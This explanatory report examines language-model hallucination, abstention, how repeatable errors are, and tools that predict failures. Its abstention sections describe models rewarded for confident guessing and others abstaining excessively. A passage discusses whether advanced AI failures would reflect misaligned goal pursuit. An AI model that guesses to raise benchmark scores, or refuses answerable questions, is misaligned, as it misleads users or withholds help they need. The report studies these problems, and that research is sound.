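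For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.005. If the training text gives no clue to the birthday, the rule cannot separate the right date from the wrong ones, and a calibrated model will generate wrong dates.

To estimate how common such gaps are, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, they prove that with at least 99% probability

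$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the fraction of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. If *s* is 20%, a perfectly calibrated base model must err at least 18% of the time when *N* is 100 million. When *N* is one million, the correction is larger and the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%.

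The bound does not make errors inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers only from a fixed list or with a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". It never errs, but it is a very poor model of ordinary text, so its δ is large. Tuning also moves a model away from calibration, so the bound no longer guarantees errors.

What counts as an error depends on which statements are defined as valid. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, has no standard of truth beyond the documents. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the theorist choose the set *V* of valid statements, as long as it contains all the training text.

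### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Tuning could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know a fact, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual way of grading discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so tuning for high scores encourages guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade responses on a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an abstention may score below a passable answer containing false statements.

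Their remedy is to print a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance *q* of being right then expects

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points if it answers, which is above zero exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. If the target is 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, the same model expects 0.2, and it should answer.

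How well this works depends on how accurately the model estimates its chance of being right. The tuned model in the earlier example assigned 92% probability to an answer that was right 60% of the time. It would answer even with a target of 0.9, where the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points, and lose an average of 3 points per question.

The net score in AA-Omniscience is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5, but the prompt doesn't state a target. A model that interprets the prompt strictly and abstains unless it is 80% sure loses an average of 0.4 points on each question it has a 70% chance of answering correctly. Kalai and colleagues want the target stated partly for this reason. Testers could also vary the target and check that a model abstains more as the penalty for wrong answers grows.

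At least one prominent leaderboard now gives some credit for abstaining. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis' current overall ranking gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to avoiding hallucinations there. With these weights, a model's overall score can fall slightly when it answers one more question correctly. For example, a model might get 68 questions right, get 22 wrong and abstain on 10, which is close to Claude Fable 5.1's result. If it correctly answered one of the 10 questions it had skipped, its accuracy would rise by one point, which would add 0.10 to the overall score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 68.8% to 71.0%, because the same 22 errors would be a share of 31 questions not answered correctly instead of 32, and that would subtract 0.11. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this problem.

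### How new training has changed abstention

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported an early case of reasoning models guessing more. On PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test of facts about people, the older reasoning model o1 got 47% of all questions right and 16% wrong, while o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong. The smaller o4-mini got 36% right and 48% wrong. Of the questions each model did not get right, o1 answered about 30% wrong, o3 about 80% and o4-mini about 75%. OpenAI attributed o3's results to its making more claims overall, which produces more right ones and more wrong ones.

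By contrast, a later small model from OpenAI abstained much more often than an earlier one. On SimpleQA, by OpenAI's figures, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Its accuracy was two percentage points lower, but it made about a third as many errors.

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's flagship models on AA-Omniscience also rose and then fell. It went from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5 and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was 4 points higher than Sol's. If Sol's accuracy was between 40% and 60%, Astra gave about half as many wrong answers, and between 14 and 23 of every 100 questions moved from wrong answers to abstentions or partial answers.

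Anthropic's Opus models moved in the opposite direction. The rate fell from about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, then rose to about 62% for Claude Opus 5. Extending either company's trend by one model would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of tuning because successive models also differ in other ways. Experiments that tune a single model give more direct evidence. Kalai and colleagues cite several in which training on human preferences reduced hallucinations, including the repetition of common misconceptions. They also cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who trained a model on facts that were new to it. Its hallucination rate fell at first and then rose as training continued. Tuning can therefore raise or lower the hallucination rate, and the direction may depend on both how long the tuning lasts and what it rewards.

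### Abstention without an invitation

People seeking advice seldom invite a model to abstain, as the prompt in AA-Omniscience does. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a test in which the Open Data Institute, a British research organization, put more than 22,000 prompts to models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT-4o. The prompts imitated questions the public might ask, such as how to apply for universal credit, and the researchers compared the responses with official government sources.

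Many of the answers were right, but quality varied a lot, especially on specialized or less common questions. The chatbots attempted every question and rarely said they did not know the answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could lead someone to spend money needlessly. GPT-OSS-20B answered that Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died, is only for guardians of a child who has died. Here too, larger models had no clear advantage, and smaller ones often gave comparable results at lower cost.

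Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates when Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience. It was also in the group of chatbots that, according to Computer Weekly, rarely admitted ignorance, which suggests that inviting a model to abstain makes a large difference. This evidence is indirect, because Computer Weekly gives no abstention rates for individual models and its questions about public services are probably easier than those in AA-Omniscience. If the invitation does make a large difference, even the low hallucination rates in the table overstate how much warning an ordinary user will get.

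### Abstaining too much

A model that always abstained would have a hallucination rate of 0% but would be useless. Its net score on AA-Omniscience would be 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem but note that no model came close to always abstaining. The one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered half the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly would then score 25, while one that always abstained would still score 0.

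MiniCPM5-1B's rate of 1% could come from good judgement, since a model this small probably lacks most of the tested facts. The model could also be abstaining on almost every question, including some it would have got right. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would have to make the model answer the questions it had skipped and count the right answers. Neither SimpleQA nor AA-Omniscience includes this step, so both detect too much guessing more easily than too much caution.

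Lower hallucination rates have sometimes come with lower accuracy. Artificial Analysis says that GPT-6 Astra avoided this, unlike some other models. Whether the trade is worthwhile again depends on *k*, the number of points lost for a wrong answer when a right answer earns one point. Claude Fable 5.1 scores about 68 − 22*k* per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about 59 − 5*k*. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only when *k* is below about 0.5, so almost anyone who minds errors at all would do better with Carbon on these questions.

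Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 4%, but is not among the top three by net score. Its net score is therefore at most 46, so it got no more than about 48% of the questions right. Compared with Carbon, its caution lost at least 10 right answers per 100 questions and avoided two or three wrong ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile only for a user to whom a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a right answer does good. The harm from an abstention also depends on what happens next. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low accuracy and low hallucination rates may suit systems that can look things up, where an abstention triggers a search.

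## Whether the same error comes back on a second attempt

A user who doubts a model's answer can ask again. If the second answer differs, at least one of the two is wrong, but a matching answer may repeat the same error. In tests by Hägele and colleagues, reasoning models' errors varied more between attempts when the models reasoned longer. In other tests, many errors came back on every attempt.

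### Bias and variance over repeated answers

Statisticians often split a model's error into bias, the error of its average prediction, and variance, the scatter of individual predictions around that average. They usually picture training the model many times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and compare its repeated answers to the same question. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

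$$I = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)},$$

where *i* runs over the questions in a test. They try several definitions of error and report similar patterns with each. The Brier version is the easiest to follow. It writes each answer as a row of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the model chooses option *c* in a share *q_c* of its attempts, and *r* is the right option, then

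$$\text{bias}^2 = (1-q_r)^2 + \sum_{c\neq r} q_c^2, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2.$$

Suppose a model facing three options chooses the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 30% of the time. Its bias² is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.54 and its variance is 1 − 0.16 − 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.66, so its error-incoherence is 0.66/1.20 = 0.55. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a bias² of 2, no variance, and an error-incoherence of 0.

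The measure has a simple meaning for someone about to ask again. The variance is the chance that two attempts give different answers. Two different answers are either one right and one wrong, or two different wrong ones. Counting both cases and dividing by the total error, which is 2(1 − *q_r*), gives

$$I = S + \tfrac{1}{2}D.$$

Here *S* is the chance that the attempt after an error is right, and *D* is the chance that it is wrong in a different way. In the example, 0.4 + 0.3/2 = 0.55. The formula also holds for a whole test if *S* and *D* are averages over all the errors.

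| Share of attempts: right, first wrong option, second wrong option | Error-incoherence | After an error: right next time | Same error | Different error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.55 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 90%, 10%, 0% | 0.90 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model with the highest error-incoherence in the table also makes the fewest errors. A value of 0.5 could mean either that half of all second attempts succeed, or that none do and every one produces a new wrong answer. Model B from the earlier example, which gets 80 of 100 questions right, would have an error-incoherence of 0 if it gave the same 20 wrong answers every time. If it instead had a one-in-five chance of failing each question on each attempt, its error-incoherence would be at least 0.8.

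### Longer reasoning and less repeatable errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, all reasoning models from 2025 or earlier. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix problems in real software. The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions about AI risk, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

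For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples per question used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples per set. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from changes in the prompt, so a user who resends the same text may see less variance. A check with 100 samples per question showed that 30 were enough for stable averages over a test, though not necessarily for individual questions.

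On SWE-bench, each attempt produces a pass or fail result for every unit test run on the agent's code. With only two outcomes, a repeated failure always counts as the same error, so the formula reduces to *I* = *S*. Error-incoherence is then the chance that a failed unit test would pass on another run.

On every task, error-incoherence was higher for questions that took the models longer reasoning on average. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the agent took. Of the models tested there, including o4-mini, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence when it took few actions, but the steepest rise. For Qwen3 on GPQA, the level of error-incoherence and its rise with reasoning length were nearly the same at every model size, although the larger models were more accurate.

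This result does not follow simply from the fact that models reason longest on hard questions and make more mistakes on them. If a model alternated only between the right answer and one wrong answer, its error-incoherence on a single question would equal its success rate on that question, and would fall as the question got harder. The observed rise suggests that errors on quick questions come mostly from a few questions that a model nearly always gets wrong. Errors on slow questions are probably spread over many questions that it sometimes gets right, or over a greater variety of wrong answers.

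Critics pointed out that reasoning length varies with question difficulty, so length itself may not matter. To address this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. One critic suggested that, on a given question, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the answer options, while a long one may lead to any of them. The pattern would then be a property of the question, whichever model answers it.

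This objection concerns the cause, so a user could still treat unusually long reasoning as a sign that another attempt might come out differently, but should not expect cutting the reasoning short to make answers more repeatable. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA for every model except Sonnet 4.

### Larger models

In a test of scale, Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters answered 5,700 MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy improved with size in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions.

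As a model grows, its errors can become both fewer and less consistent. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4, and each tenfold increase in size halves bias² and cuts variance by a fifth. After two such increases, bias² is 0.15 and variance is 0.256. Total error has fallen from 1 to about 0.41, while error-incoherence has risen from 0.40 to 0.63.

Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not trend upwards on the hardest MMLU questions. Critics complained that the paper emphasized increases in error-incoherence, even though it stayed level or fell with model size in most of the experiments. This criticism affects the claim about repeatability. The blog post by Hägele and colleagues now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the data better than a general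 rise. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Faulty answer keys may explain part of the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions. If the key is wrong, a model that always gives the correct answer is scored as making the same mistake every time, which counts as pure bias. As a model improves, such questions make up a growing share of its scored errors on easy items, so error-incoherence falls even if its real mistakes are as variable as before. Hägele and colleagues assume for simplicity that the keys contain no mistakes.

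### Small networks that imitate an optimizer

The clearest rise with size comes from a more artificial experiment. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of the same general type as language models to imitate a hand-written procedure for finding the lowest point of

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A\,(x-b).$$

This function is a four-dimensional bowl with its lowest point at *b*. The matrix *A* makes it curve 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The procedure moves downhill in steps of fixed length. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They took the current position as a string of digits and learned to predict the next step.

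The researchers then ran each network from 4,096 starting points for 2,048 steps, letting it continue from its own output. Bias was the distance between the average end point and the bottom of the bowl, and variance was the scatter of the end points. Both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up more of the remaining error. They conclude that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

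The experiment provides little evidence about whether an error would recur. The networks always chose the most probable next digit, so a second run from the same starting point should end in the same place. The variance here measures how much the end points differ across starting points. If the starting points surround the bottom of the bowl, the end points of a network that always stops one unit short would form a ring around the bottom. Their average would be at the bottom, so the network would have no bias and a high variance, even though it made the same mistake every time.

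### What the measure says about misalignment

Hägele and colleagues asked how very capable AI systems will fail. They associate bias with misalignment, in which a system consistently pursues a goal that its developers did not intend, and variance with erratic behaviour that serves no goal. Because variance dominated on long tasks, they suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

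Most of the criticism concerns this step. In ordinary language, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or works against its own aims. Error-incoherence is narrower and measures only whether separate attempts go wrong in the same way, so a broken program that answers "B" to everything would have an error-incoherence of 0. The paper also reports a survey in which six people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by coherence in roughly the ordinary sense. It presents the survey results alongside those of the experiments, although the two measure different properties.

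Critics also noted that error-incoherence is a share, so it doesn't measure how much a model errs. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias² of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of 0.999, but it almost never errs. A consistent error also doesn't imply an unwanted goal. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception about chemistry.

Another objection is that the measure pools several kinds of failure. A coding agent may lose track of an instruction it read an hour earlier, not open a file that would have warned it, or have all the information and judge it badly. One critic proposed repeating the instruction just before the decisive step. If the failure then disappears, the agent had lost track of the instruction. These distinctions matter for repairing an agent and for deciding whether its failures have anything to do with its goals.

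These objections weaken the argument about misalignment, but they do not refute the narrower finding that, on the tasks tested, errors that followed long reasoning were less likely to recur in the same form.

### What averaging and voting can repair

If errors vary between attempts, combining several answers should remove some of them. When attempts are independent, the variance of their sum grows in proportion to their number, *E*. Taking the average divides the sum by *E* and therefore its variance by *E*², which leaves

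$$\text{error}(E) = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}.$$

In the three-option example, averaging ten attempts reduces the error from 1.20 to 0.54 + 0.066 = 0.606 and the error-incoherence from 0.55 to 0.11. Averaging more attempts cannot bring the error below 0.54. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern by collecting 320 o4-mini answers to each GPQA question and averaging them in groups of size *E*, up to 32. Variance fell as 1/*E* and bias did not change.

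A majority vote keeps only the most common answer. With two options and a model that is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 independent attempts is right about 75% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. If the model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, the vote is unanimous, and a user could easily mistake that for strong evidence that the answer is right.

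Neither method suits an agent whose actions have lasting effects. Nobody can average ten runs if the first one has already deleted the files.

### Errors that return ten times out of ten

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, looked for stable errors by withholding a fact the model needed. Contracts and manuals often give familiar words a special meaning and define them in only one place. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit, and a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Someone who sees only that clause would probably think the distributor must also report misuse of a similar, unlisted name. GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, got this question wrong without the definition and right with it.

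For a controlled test, the researchers created vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and multiple-choice questions that depend on them. Without seeing the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered each question once with its most probable output and then ten times with random sampling.

| Type of word | Questions | First answer wrong | Same wrong answer in all ten samples | Majority of samples still wrong |
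|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 461 | 168 | 74 (44%) | 110 (65%) |
| Invented word | 158 | 40 | 12 (30%) | 23 (58%) |
| Word with its usual meaning | 142 | 21 | 7 (33%) | 9 (43%) |
| All | 761 | 229 | 93 (41%) | 142 (62%) |

The redefined words caused the most errors, and those errors were the most likely to recur, probably because the usual meaning of a redefined word points to a particular wrong answer, while an invented word has no usual meaning. Disagreement between the samples was also a poor predictor of these errors. On a subset of the questions, it separated wrong answers about redefined words from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. The model's stated confidence did no better than chance, at 0.46.

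Asking a model the same question again cannot supply a fact it lacks. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 70% to 97% when the prompt included the source's definition of the word. Accuracy reached only 71% when the model first wrote its own explanation of the word, because the explanation corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Errors on real contracts were harder to fix. Adding the definition corrected 163 of GPT-5.6-terra's 320 errors on 1,500 questions but introduced 83 new ones. Some answers also depended on other parts of the contract, including an exhibit missing from the public copy.

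The 41% figure probably overstates how often errors recur in general. Wu and Xiao built the questions around missing information, and the first answer was the model's most probable one, which random samples are likely to repeat. The table also includes only answers that were wrong at first, so it leaves out any right answers that a vote would have overturned. Ten matching samples don't prove that an error is permanent, because a wrong answer with a 74% chance on each attempt would still appear ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

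Some of the answer keys are doubtful too, because language models drafted them along with the questions. One researcher checked 27 questions, most of them chosen because two models had disagreed about the source, and rejected 14. Removing those 14 did not change the count of 93 stable errors out of 229, but nobody has checked most of the other keys.

These results don't contradict the finding about long reasoning. Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models on problems that mostly contain the information needed to solve them, while DeepSeek V4 Flash lacked a definition and did not write out its reasoning before each vote. Either difference could make errors more stable. A second attempt may fix a slip in a long calculation if the model has the information it needs, but it won't supply a definition from a page the model never saw.

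### Where smaller models first go wrong

Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, also argue that errors are consistent, specifically those of smaller models. They ran Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B ten times on questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. For each family, they kept the questions on which the larger model's success rate was at least 60 percentage points higher. Gemini 3 Pro then read the smaller model's failed attempts and assigned the first mistake in each to one of five stages, from misreading the text to misstating the final answer.

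Lin and Huang measured consistency using the entropy of the stages where first mistakes occurred, which shows how widely the mistakes are spread. They divided it by its largest possible value, so the result is 0 if every first mistake falls at the same stage and 1 if the mistakes are spread evenly. For example, nine mistakes at one stage and one at another give about 0.20. The averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 across subjects and models. Most mistakes came when the model turned the problem into mathematics or carried out the steps. Lin and Huang conclude that the failures reflect gaps in ability and are not random.

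The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Ten different arithmetic slips would all fall at the same stage and score 0, even if they led to ten different wrong answers. The choice of questions also guarantees that the smaller model fails often, because a model that trails another by 60 percentage points can succeed at most 40% of the time. The study suggests that a smaller model tends to get stuck at the same point in a problem. It doesn't show that a larger model's remaining errors are any less consistent, because the researchers examined the larger models mainly on questions they usually got right.

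### Rewording the request

A second attempt often comes with new wording. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still succeed when a prompt changes in this way. They started with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words. They expanded each prompt into a group of ten by rephrasing it, adding a harmless extra instruction, or changing a detail such as the word count. Their measure, reliable@10, counts a group as a success only if the model satisfies all ten prompts.

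GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and about 78% on reliable@10, a relative drop of 18.3% and the smallest among 46 models. The relative drop was 54.7% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. GPT-5 is the newest and largest of these three models, but they differ in too many ways to attribute its smaller drop to scale alone. Accuracy on the original prompts did not fully predict reliable@10, since Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th on the first measure and 7th on the second.

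GPT-5 passes 95.9% of individual prompts and passes all ten versions of a prompt 78% of the time. If its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only about 66% of the time. The higher score suggests that its failures cluster in certain groups of prompts, so a user who gets a bad response to one version is more likely than usual to get a bad response to the next.

The measure combines several sources of failure. A request for about 450 words is a slightly different task from a request for at least 400, and a model may fail one of ten prompts purely by chance. To separate the effect of wording from chance, a tester would also have to repeat the identical prompt ten times. In a preliminary experiment with Qwen3-8B, asking for at most 610 words instead of 600 made many responses fail, though some of those failures may have been ordinary variation between attempts.

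The most effective remedy that Dong and colleagues tried was to generate several responses and reject the bad ones. With it, Qwen3-4B outperformed Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest open model in their comparison. This approach can succeed where voting fails, because it needs only one good response and a way to recognize it. A word count is easy to check, but many requests have no such test.

Hägele and colleagues also cite *Brittlebench* (Romanou et al., 2026), which separated variation caused by task difficulty from variation caused by rewording. Changes that kept the meaning of a prompt lowered accuracy by up to 12%. Tuned models in the 2024 *Nature* study were steadier under rewording than base models, but the newer results show that tuning has not removed the problem.

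### How tuning could make errors more repeatable

Because of the objective used in reward training, we might expect tuning to make errors more likely to recur. In the earlier two-answer example, where A is right for 60% of questions and B for the rest, tuning raised the model's probability of answering A from 60% to 92%.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 48% | 42% |
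| Chance that an error recurs on the next attempt | 50% | 82% |

The tuned model makes slightly fewer errors, but most of them now come from questions where B is right and the model nearly always answers A. A second attempt therefore corrects only 18% of its errors, compared with half of the base model's. Voting helps the tuned model less for the same reason.

This calculation applies to short answers, and reasoning may restore some of the variation between attempts. Sampling temperature also matters, because at a temperature of zero errors should recur whatever the model's training. Hägele and colleagues sampled Qwen3 at a temperature of 0.6, and a different setting would have changed their figures. They compared base and tuned versions of Qwen3 only on accuracy, so their results don't show whether tuning has the predicted effect.

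Tuning can also change which questions a model gets wrong. Hägele and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bui and colleagues of models that differ only in their fine-tuning random seed, which determines chance details such as the order of the training examples. Two such models can have identical accuracy and still disagree on 70% of individual predictions. An error that one version makes every time may therefore be absent from the next, even if the developer changes only the seed.

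## Programs that predict which items a model will fail

An assessor is a program that estimates how likely a model is to fail a question before the model answers it. Checking for errors by repeating the question, in contrast, takes several runs of the model and can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Current assessors rank questions by likelihood of failure fairly well for the kinds of question they were trained on, and less well for new kinds.

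### Building an assessor

The builder runs the model on thousands of items with known answers and records each success and failure. Each item is described by a list of numbers, called features, which might represent its length, its vocabulary or the knowledge it requires. A statistical program learns which features go with failure. A common choice is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The builder then tests the program on items held back from training. These may come from the same tests as the training items, or from a task or whole benchmark that was not used in training. Only the second kind of test resembles using the model for a new kind of work.

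*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes some earlier attempts to predict model failures. In 2022, a small language model used as an assessor rejected nearly half of the items a larger model would have failed, without running the larger model. In another study, which covered more than 100 tasks, predictions of success were better than those based on the models' own confidence. Human forecasts are easy to beat. When Nicholas Carlini asked visitors to his website to forecast GPT-4's answers, they did only slightly better than chance.

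### Choosing what to reject

Rejecting half of the failures is useful only if the assessor doesn't also reject too many correct answers. Suppose an assessor rates 1,000 held-out items, of which the model gets 840 right. The assessor's predictions fall into four groups.

| Predicted chance of success | Items | Wrong answers | Error rate if the user accepts this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
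| 98% | 500 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 250 | 25 | 4.7% |
| 70% | 150 | 45 | 8.9% |
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 16.0% |

A user who tolerates 5% errors sets the threshold at 90% and gives the model 750 items. This avoids 125 of the 160 errors but also gives up 125 correct answers. The assessor's AUROC is 0.88, about as high as any in the experiments below, so the example shows roughly what such a score means in practice.

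The stated error rates are estimates, so with 10 errors in 500 items, the true rate could be as high as about 3.4% at 95% confidence. A builder who tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best will also tend to underestimate the error rate, unless they measure it again on new items. The rate applies only to users whose items resemble those in the test.

PredictaBoard, the benchmark from Pacchiardi and colleagues, scores a model and its assessor as a pair, so a less accurate model can score higher if its errors are easier to predict. For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 items right, but its assessor predicts a 90% chance of success for every item. Someone who tolerates only 5% errors can't use that pair, because the assessor doesn't separate the items the model is likely to fail from the rest. Researchers can improve a pair's score with a better assessor, a more predictable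 model, or both. PredictaBoard supplies item-by-item results of leading models on popular tests, so anyone can work on assessors without paying to run the models.

### Eighteen scales of demand

An assessor's success depends heavily on its features. Statistics about an item's words may predict failures well on one benchmark but not at all on another. Zhou and colleagues tried to find features that apply to any text question. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each item's demands on 18 scales, whereas the 2024 *Nature* study used a single scale of human difficulty.

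Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, and modelling what other people believe. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. Of the last two, atypicality measures how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or online, and volume measures how long a competent person would need for it. Volume is included because ten easy sums graded as one item are harder than one sum, though the arithmetic is no more advanced. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess fails. It is 75% for a question with four options and close to 100% for a good open question.

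Each demand scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 can solve an item at level 3, and one in 1,000 can solve an item at level 4. These levels come from written descriptions with worked examples, and the researchers did not count how many people could solve each item. One medical question about a 58-year-old man scores 5 for applied science, which includes medicine, 4 for natural science, 3 for logical reasoning, and 0 for spatial reasoning.

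GPT-4o rated each item on each scale. It received the scale's description and the item, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number. The collection has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which makes nearly 290,000 ratings. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 by hand. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The five had helped develop the scales, so outsiders might agree with GPT-4o less.

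The researchers also dropped about a sixth of the original collection because GPT-4o rated the answer key as wrong or the question as subjective or ambiguous. They later dropped another 12% because two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. These cuts reduce noise, but people's real questions are often ambiguous, and an assessor may do worse on them than on the cleaned collection.

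### Reading a model's abilities from its success curves

Zhou and colleagues measure an ability by plotting a model's success rate against the items' level of demand for that ability. An item that demands a lot of chemistry may also require hard mathematics, so at each level they use only items on which no other demand is higher. At level 3 of natural science, for example, they keep an item if its other demands are all 3 or below.

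They then fit a falling logistic curve and define the ability as the area under it. This area is close to the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 for natural science, based on 3,785 items, and its accuracy on those items is 62%. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, accuracy would drop below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3.

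A model fails half of the items at its ability level, so that level isn't a safe limit. Users must stay further below it when the curve is flatter. The curves were steep for attention and for recognizing the limits of one's knowledge, so those demands separate likely successes from likely failures quite sharply. The curves were much flatter for social science knowledge.

The profiles roughly explain some failures. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the shortfall on the second scale predicts failure. Among the 15 models in the study, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to reason at length were stronger in logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. In both families where the researchers compared sizes, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest on nearly every scale.

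### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

To predict each model's success on an item, the researchers trained one random forest per model on the 19 numbers that describe the item. They compared this ADeLe assessor with two assessors that use the question's text. One is a random forest that uses averaged word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they trained further to predict success. Training took 4 seconds for the ADeLe assessor, 160 seconds for the one using word vectors, and 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama.

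| Held-back items | ADeLe: AUROC | Calibration error, points | Word vectors: AUROC | Calibration error, points | Llama: AUROC | Calibration error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 1.1 | 0.81 | 3.2 | 0.84 | 4.3 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 4.7 | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 3.7 | 0.48 | 11.4 | 0.69 | 12.1 |

These figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the accurate ones. ADeLe ranked failures better than the Llama assessor on unfamiliar tasks but no better on familiar ones. On familiar tasks, its probabilities were much better calibrated. Its AUROC still fell from 0.84 to 0.75 on new benchmarks, a loss of more than a quarter of its margin over chance (0.5).

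Assessors using word vectors did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama-3.1-405B. The design of the test may partly explain this. Withholding an easy benchmark lowers the average success rate in the remaining data, so an assessor that finds no useful signal in the new items will overestimate their risk of failure. Withholding a hard benchmark has the opposite effect. When the predictions are pooled, such an assessor therefore rates easy items as riskier than hard ones.

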